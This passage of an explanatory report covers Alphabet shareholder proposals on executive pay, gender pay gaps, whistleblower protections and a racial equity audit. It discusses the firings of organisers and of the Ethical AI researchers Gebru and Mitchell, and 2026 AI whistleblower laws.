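About sixty pages later, the board asked shareholders to vote against No. 6, the proposal to study that idea. The board did not mention the bonus in its reply, although the bonus was the best available evidence that the study was no longer needed. It may have wanted to avoid appearing to give in, and it may also have objected to a formal report that would set out measures in public. Investors who read only the opposing statement would not have known that the company was about to do much of what the proponents wanted.

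The letter did not specify the size of the bonus or the measures for awarding it. At the start of 2022, Alphabet disclosed that four senior executives could each earn up to $2 million a year under the scheme, depending on their contribution to the company's social and environmental goals. The bonus came on top of their existing pay, so an executive who missed every goal would lose none of their salary or stock. The proponents had asked about making part of the executives' stock depend on such goals, which could have been tougher.

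The scheme also fell outside the SEC's later clawback rule to the extent that it rewarded social and environmental results.

Alphabet may have since dropped the environmental and social bonus. Boardroom Alpha's summary of the 2026 pay programme does not mention it. Under that programme, senior executives receive some stock that vests over time and some that depends on how Alphabet's shareholder return compares with that of the S&P 100, a group of large American companies. The omission is weak evidence, since a short summary could easily leave out a payment much smaller than the stock awards.

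Many outside investors evidently objected to executive pay without wanting diversity targets in executives' contracts. In Alphabet's 2020 advisory vote on executive pay, 158.4 million votes were cast against the package. If both founders voted in favour, about 66% of the outside vote opposed it, roughly twice the support for No. 9 at the same meeting. In 2026, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting*, a majority of votes outside the Class B block again opposed the company's pay programme.

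### Equal pay and the median gap

The pay-gap proposals dealt with all employees' pay, not just executives'. In No. 9 of 2019 and No. 12 of 2020, the proponents asked Alphabet to report its global median gender pay gap, which is the difference between men's and women's median earnings as a percentage of men's. The 2020 proposal also covered a racial pay gap.

Google already published a pay equity analysis, but it answered a different question. It compared people in the same job and adjusted for things such as location, level and performance. The difference is easiest to see in an invented company with ten employees:

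| Job | Salary | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | $150,000 | 3 | 2 |
| Support | $100,000 | 2 | 3 |

Men and women earn the same in each job, so an analysis like Google's finds no gap. But the median man is an engineer on $150,000 and the median woman works in support on $100,000, so the median pay gap is 33%.

The proponents wanted the second number because it reflects who gets the better-paid jobs. If a company hires women into lower levels than equally qualified men, adjusting for level hides the resulting pay gap. But the median can change sharply in a small workforce. If one woman in the invented company moves from support to engineering, the gap falls from 33% to zero, although two women still work in support. The median would not jump like this in a workforce as large as Google's, but it still cannot show whether a gap comes from discrimination, career choices or the supply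 of qualified applicants.

UK law requires large employers to publish median pay gaps between men and women. The 2019 proposal quoted Google's UK gaps as 16% for hourly pay and 27% for bonuses, and the 2020 proposal gave newer figures of 20% for base pay and 30% for bonuses. Google meanwhile reported no statistically significant pay differences between men and women for the 89% of its employees covered by an earlier pay equity analysis. Both results could be true, since women made up 30.9% of its workforce but only 25.5% of senior leadership.

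The board relied on the adjusted analysis. When Google found an unexplained difference within a job group, it raised pay across that group. Its 2018 analysis led to $9.7 million in adjustments for 10,677 people, an average of about $900 each. New hires received 49% of the money. Alphabet told shareholders in 2020 that its 2019 analysis covered 93% of employees and led to $5.1 million in adjustments.

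These were real corrections, but they did not address the proponents' argument about access to better jobs. In 2019 the board partly conceded that point by saying that Google would review how it assigned new employees to levels, and then its performance ratings and promotions. In its 2020 reply, the board did not report what the review had found. The board also did not explain why Google could not calculate a figure for its worldwide staff that it already produced for Britain.

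The board could reasonably have objected that a global median combines countries with very different pay, but it did not. If a company employs a larger share of its women than of its men in countries with lower wages, its global gap will widen even if it treats men and women identically within each country. Separate figures for each country would have been more useful.

Support for the request fell from 15.6% in 2018 to 11.1% in 2019 and 4.8% in 2020. Estimated outside support fell from 38% to 27% and then 13%. Google's growing disclosures may have satisfied some shareholders, and the addition of race probably made the 2020 request harder to support. Google had data on employees' gender worldwide but analysed race and ethnicity only in the United States, so it could not produce the global racial figure the proponents wanted.

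The low vote also made the proposal easy to exclude. The threshold, which was 3% when Alphabet used it against the employee-director proposal, was 10% for a proposal voted on at least three times in five years. The 2020 proposal won 4.9% of the votes for and against, and no pay-gap proposal appeared on the 2021 ballot.

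## What did the whistleblower proposals ask for, before and after the AI ethics researchers left?

The proposals on harassment and pay dealt with how Alphabet treats its staff. In 2020 and 2021 shareholders also voted on how it treats employees who object to what it builds and sells. American law gives these employees little help, because most whistleblower statutes protect only reports of illegal acts. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, for example, a listed company may not punish an employee for reporting suspected fraud on shareholders. California protects reports of almost any suspected breach of a law or regulation. Neither law covers engineers who object to a lawful surveillance contract because they think it will hurt people.

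In an open letter of March 2021, Google employees themselves called the existing law "wholly insufficient" and wanted protection for researchers who speak out about harmful technology (Schweller, 2021, *Alphabet Shareholder Requests Stronger Whistleblower Protections for Google Employees*).

### From a board study to an outside review

Trillium Asset Management, a sustainable investment firm, filed both whistleblower proposals, and the non-profit Open MIC helped organise them. In proposal No. 14, printed in Alphabet's *2020 Proxy Statement* (2020), Trillium asked the board to evaluate the company's whistleblower policies and study whether it could expand them. The expanded policies might cover "information concerning the public interest" or the rights in the UN's declaration of human rights. Trillium did not say whether these policies would protect an employee who went to the press or only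 one who went to management.

In proposal No. 8 of Alphabet's *2021 Proxy Statement* (2021), Trillium now asked for a third-party review of how effectively the company's whistleblower policies protected human rights, with a report on Alphabet's website. However, Trillium no longer asked the company to study wider protection. A reviewer might have recommended it anyway, but the 2020 request addressed the gap in the law more directly.

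Much of the supporting evidence stayed the same. Fourteen human rights groups had urged Google in 2018 to protect whistleblowers, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development had warned that a ban on retaliation is unlikely to encourage reporting unless a company enforces it. Trillium also cited a 2019 George Washington University report that linked more internal reports to fewer fines and lawsuits. That link does not show that reporting prevents fines and lawsuits, since well-run companies may both attract more reports and break fewer laws. It also provides little evidence about complaints over lawful products.

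Ross LaJeunesse, Google's former head of international relations, was a more relevant example. He said in January 2020 that the company had sidelined him after he pushed for a human rights programme covering its products. Google said it had reorganised his team and offered him another job. The 2021 proposal cited a news article about his case in its footnotes.

### The 2019 firings

A dispute over workplace organising shaped the 2020 proposal. In 2019 Google settled an earlier case with the NLRB, the federal labour agency, and had to tell workers that it would not retaliate against them for using their rights. That November employees protested that the company's investigations team was retaliating. Google then fired four employees who had led internal protests, including Laurence Berland, and in December it fired a security engineer, Kathryn Spiers.

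After Google hired a consulting firm known for anti-union work, Spiers had created a pop-up notice reminding colleagues of their right to organise. According to Connecticut Public (2020), Google said it fired her for abusing her access to internal tools. The company accused the others of breaking data security rules.

On 2 December 2020 the NLRB issued a complaint, which is similar to a prosecutor's charge, accusing Google of illegally spying on several workers and then firing Berland and Spiers (Abril, 2020, *Google illegally fired two activist employees, federal labor board alleges*). If a judge had upheld the complaint, Google might have had to rehire both and give them back pay.

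By the time Fortune (2021) reported on the trial that September, the agency was also arguing that Google had fired people for protesting against its work with US Customs and Border Protection. This argument could have helped to close part of the gap in whistleblower law, because federal labour law protects employees who act together over their own working conditions but much less clearly protects a protest over whom the employer sells to. The 2020 complaint showed only that the agency's lawyers were willing to argue the point, though Berland had said it "makes clear that workers have the right to speak to issues of ethical business".

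Google settled the case before a judge ruled on it. Berland settled privately in July 2021. The trial stopped after the judge ordered Google to hand over 1,507 documents about its work with the consultants, which was part of a campaign against worker activism known inside the company as Project Vivian. In March 2022 Google settled with six more engineers, four of whom it had fired. Vice's *Google Settles With Four Engineers Over Complaint It Fired Them for Organizing* reported that none of the four would get their jobs back and that a non-disclosure agreement covered the terms. The NLRB did not object, and the judge dismissed the case, according to Dave and Love.

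Google continued to defend its conduct, with a spokesperson saying in a statement that the company had always supported employees' right to discuss working conditions and stood by its security policies (ABC 17 News, *Google settles with 6 engineers who alleged they faced retaliation for organizing*). But Spiers said that workers had "no real recourse" against a company prepared to defend its firings before a judge (Masmoudi, 2022, *Today's News & Commentary*).

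The legal route was slow. The workers filed their charge in December 2019 and waited more than two years for a settlement, and the people Google had fired did not return. The settlement does not establish which side was right about the firings.

### Gebru, Mitchell and the disputed paper

On the day of the NLRB complaint, Timnit Gebru announced that Google had fired her. She and Margaret Mitchell led the company's Ethical AI team. The dispute began with *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper they had written with the linguist Emily Bender and others.

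The paper was about large language models, AI systems that learn to produce text by predicting words. It argued that training ever larger models uses a great deal of energy, and that models pick up prejudices from internet text in quantities nobody can properly check. It also warned that readers may mistake fluent output for understanding. These conclusions were awkward for Google, which used language models in its search engine, but the paper did not accuse the company of breaking any law.

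Managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of the Google authors. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, said the paper left out relevant work on making models more efficient and less biased, and had reached the company's reviewers only a day before its deadline. Gebru asked who had raised the objections, and she set conditions for staying. She wrote that if Google could not meet them, she would agree on a leaving date with her managers.

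Google replied that it would not meet Gebru's conditions and accepted her resignation immediately, also citing an email in which she had criticised the company to colleagues. Gebru says she never resigned. The two accounts agree on most events. Gebru had raised the possibility of leaving, but Google ended her employment at once, without discussing a date.

Mitchell publicly criticised how Google treated Gebru. Google locked her out of its systems in January 2021 and fired her on 19 February. It said she had broken its code of conduct and security policies, including by moving confidential documents and other employees' private data outside the company. Mitchell had reportedly used a script to search her messages for evidence of discrimination against Gebru. It can be reasonable for a company to forbid such searches and for an employee who suspects retaliation to run them anyway.

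Trillium quoted the employees' open letter about Gebru in its 2021 proposal. It did not mention Mitchell there, almost certainly because Google fired her about two months after the filing deadline.

### The arguments over an outside review

In 2020 Trillium's Jonas Kron argued that whistleblower protection would help Alphabet manage its staff, its products and their effects on human rights. Open MIC's *Shareholders Want Google to Protect — Not Punish — Employees* also cited the loss of skilled staff and damage to the brand. By 2021 Kron was making a simpler argument, that the board had called its policies adequate a year earlier and the disputes since then suggested they were not.

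He also said that "whistleblowers protect investors, not management", because managers have a personal interest in avoiding embarrassment. This argument is good when employees report fraud, which usually costs shareholders money once it comes out. It is less convincing when an employee objects to a lawful, profitable contract, because the objection may cost investors money. Trillium could answer that such contracts put a company's reputation at risk, but it did not estimate that risk.

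Open MIC concentrated on the reasons Google gave for firing people. In Open MIC's *Alphabet shareholder pushes Google for better whistleblower protections*, associate director Hannah Lucal said the company used trade secrets and data policy "as an excuse for retaliating against worker organizers". She suggested Mitchell's case might be another example. Google had cited security or access rules in the 2019 cases and again in Mitchell's. That pattern fits Lucal's explanation, but it would also appear if activists at Google often searched for or shared internal information. The best argument for the review Trillium requested is that an outsider with access to the files could have compared these cases with how Google treated other employees who broke the same rules.

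The Alphabet Workers Union, launched in January 2021, cared more about information reaching colleagues. Andrew Gainer-Dewar, a software engineer and member, said that if a project "goes off the rails", those who know about it should be able to tell the others. Google's staff had learned about its military and censorship projects this way before campaigning against them. Management might call such a disclosure a leak, so the union was asking for more than a safe way to report concerns to the company's own investigators.

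Alphabet argued that its policies were already sufficient. They banned retaliation against anyone who reported a breach of the law, of company policy or of the code of conduct, "including our human rights commitments". On paper, that protection is much broader than whistleblower law. For example, an employee could report that a lawful product broke Google's published AI principles, which ruled out technology that contravenes human rights.

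But Alphabet wrote those commitments, investigated the complaints and decided whether retaliation had occurred. An employee who disagreed had no clear way to enforce the policy outside the company. Trillium questioned whether the policy worked, and the board responded mainly by describing what the policy said.

### The board's two replies

The board reused most of its 2020 reply in 2021:

| Subject | 2020 reply | 2021 reply |
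|---|---|---|
| Retaliation | Policies "strictly prohibit" it | Same wording |
| Complaints | Alphabet investigates them and limits who learns the complainant's identity | Same wording |
| Retaliation claims | Alphabet investigates them and disciplines staff if it finds proof | Same wording |
| Annual investigations report | Shared with employees "for the past six years" | Same wording, still "six years" |
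| Trillium's allegations | No direct response | Disagrees with "a number of the claims", without saying which |
| New commitments | None | Six, dating from September 2020 |
| Conclusion | Existing policies are adequate | Existing policies and practices are adequate |

The unchanged "six years" suggests that nobody revised the old text very carefully. The board also did not mention Gebru or the NLRB complaint, although it may have had legal reasons not to discuss a pending case.

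The commitments came from the settlement of the shareholder lawsuits over sexual harassment. Alphabet promised to:

- keep improving its investigations, including how quickly it responded and how it reopened cases
- offer complainants in harassment, discrimination or retaliation cases four follow-up meetings over two years
- keep analysing its data on investigations
- tell employees how it investigates harassment and other allegations
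- continue to let people who settled sexual harassment claims disclose the facts
- report to the board on how well its harassment and retaliation programmes worked

Some of these commitments would help any whistleblower. A researcher who reported retaliation could get the follow-up meetings and a faster investigation. But none of the six mentions human rights or provides for an independent reviewer. The last is closest to Trillium's request, though management would assess its own programmes and shareholders would not see the result. The commitments also predate Gebru's departure, so the board could not present them as a response to it.

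### Support doubled

Proposal No. 14 received 30,952,422 votes in favor in 2020, with 598,225,161 against and 2,553,747 abstentions. That is 4.9% of the total, or about 13% excluding the founders' votes. NBIM, the manager of Norway's oil fund, voted against it. The request to report on arbitration won 42% by the same measure at that meeting, so investors were willing to back a workplace proposal. They may have found "the public interest" too vague a standard for company policy.

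Proposal No. 8 won 10.38% of the vote in 2021, according to PRI's *Report on Whistleblower Policies and Practices*. If the founders cast about 62% of the votes, as they did in 2020, support among other shareholders was roughly 27%. Using the founders' 51% of voting power instead gives 21%, which is probably too low because many other shareholders do not vote.

Support therefore about doubled in a year. The NLRB complaint and the departures of Gebru and Mitchell probably helped, but Trillium had also replaced an open-ended request with a more precise one. The vote totals don't show how much each of these contributed.

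The 2022 ballot had no proposal on whistleblower policies, possibly because of a change in SEC rules. For meetings from 2022, a proposal needed 15% of the vote on its second appearance to avoid exclusion, up from 6%, and No. 8 had won only about 10%. Whistle Stop Capital's 2022 proposal on concealment clauses was partly related, but it concerned unlawful acts and so did not address the gap in whistleblower law.

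### The racial equity audit

Gebru's case appeared again in a 2022 proposal that made a different request. The Nathan Cummings Foundation and its co-filers urged the board to commission an independent audit of Alphabet's harmful effects on Black people, Indigenous people and other people of colour. Employees, contractors and civil rights groups would help decide what the audit examined, and Alphabet would publish the report.

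Most of the evidence concerned products. For example, a Google image-recognition tool labelled a thermometer a gun when a person of colour held it, but an electronic device when a white person did. The filers also raised alleged retaliation, noting that nine members of Congress had written to the company about Gebru, and that employees who reported racism said they had been told to "assume good intent", seek counselling or take leave.

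The board replied in Alphabet's *2022 Proxy Statement* (2022) that the company was already doing this work. Alphabet had appointed a head of civil rights and a global head of human rights, met its 2025 goal for minority representation in leadership early, and hired Debo Adegbile, a civil rights lawyer at WilmerHale, to advise it. A specialist team handled complaints against senior executives and reported the results to the board's audit committee. The board identified Marian Croak as the leader of Alphabet's responsible AI work but did not mention Gebru or answer the claims of retaliation.

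Both sides quoted Sundar Pichai's statement that racial equity would help Google build more helpful products. The board cited it as a sign of commitment, while Investor Alliance for Human Rights' *2022 Alphabet Inc. (GOOGL) Shareholder Proposals* (2022) used it to argue for the audit. Open MIC's letter to shareholders, filed as a *Notice of Exempt Solicitation Pursuant to Rule 14a-103*, pointed out that other large companies had carried out such audits and that Sheryl Sandberg had praised the results of Meta's.

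The racial equity audit proposal won 22.39% of the vote, according to PRI's *Racial Equity Audit at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*. Open MIC reported 64.3% independent support, more than double the estimate for the whistleblower review, although both requests involved an outside reviewer and a published report. Investors had more examples of racial equity audits to go by, and this one covered products used by billions of people as well as the treatment of staff.

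In March 2023 Google published a civil rights audit by WilmerHale. The audit gave the filers much of what they had requested, though Google had chosen a firm that was already advising it. A later version of the proposal cited a former employee's lawsuit over discrimination and retaliation. PRI's *Racial equity audit* lists that version as withdrawn, and the WilmerHale audit may be the reason.

### What the law protects in 2026

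Since 1 January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has barred developers of the most powerful AI models, including Google, from punishing covered employees who report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a "catastrophic risk". Employees can report to a manager with authority over them, the state's attorney general or a federal authority. They need reasonable cause to believe the danger exists but do not have to identify a broken law. The law also protects reports that the developer has violated SB 53 itself.

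SB 53 requires the largest developers to offer an anonymous reporting channel, update the person who made the report every month, and brief directors and officers at least once a quarter. It also helps in disputes like the one Google had over its security rules, because if an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must provide clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway.

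The protection, however, covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and it excludes contractors. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, through one of a few listed events, such as an AI-assisted biological attack. Gebru's concerns about bias, energy use and misleading text would not have qualified, nor would an objection to a border surveillance contract.

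Staff in Europe have separate protection under the EU's whistleblower directive, whose adoption Trillium cited in its 2020 proposal. Since August 2026 the directive has covered reports of breaches of the EU's AI Act. It still applies only to breaches of the law, but the AI Act makes some harmful uses of AI illegal.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect contractors and current and former employees who report violations of federal law, security weaknesses, or a failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. Employers could not use arbitration agreements to keep their claims out of court. The bill sets no minimum number of deaths or injuries, so it would cover many dangers that SB 53 leaves out. A researcher worried about a biased but lawful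 product would still have to show that it endangered the public.
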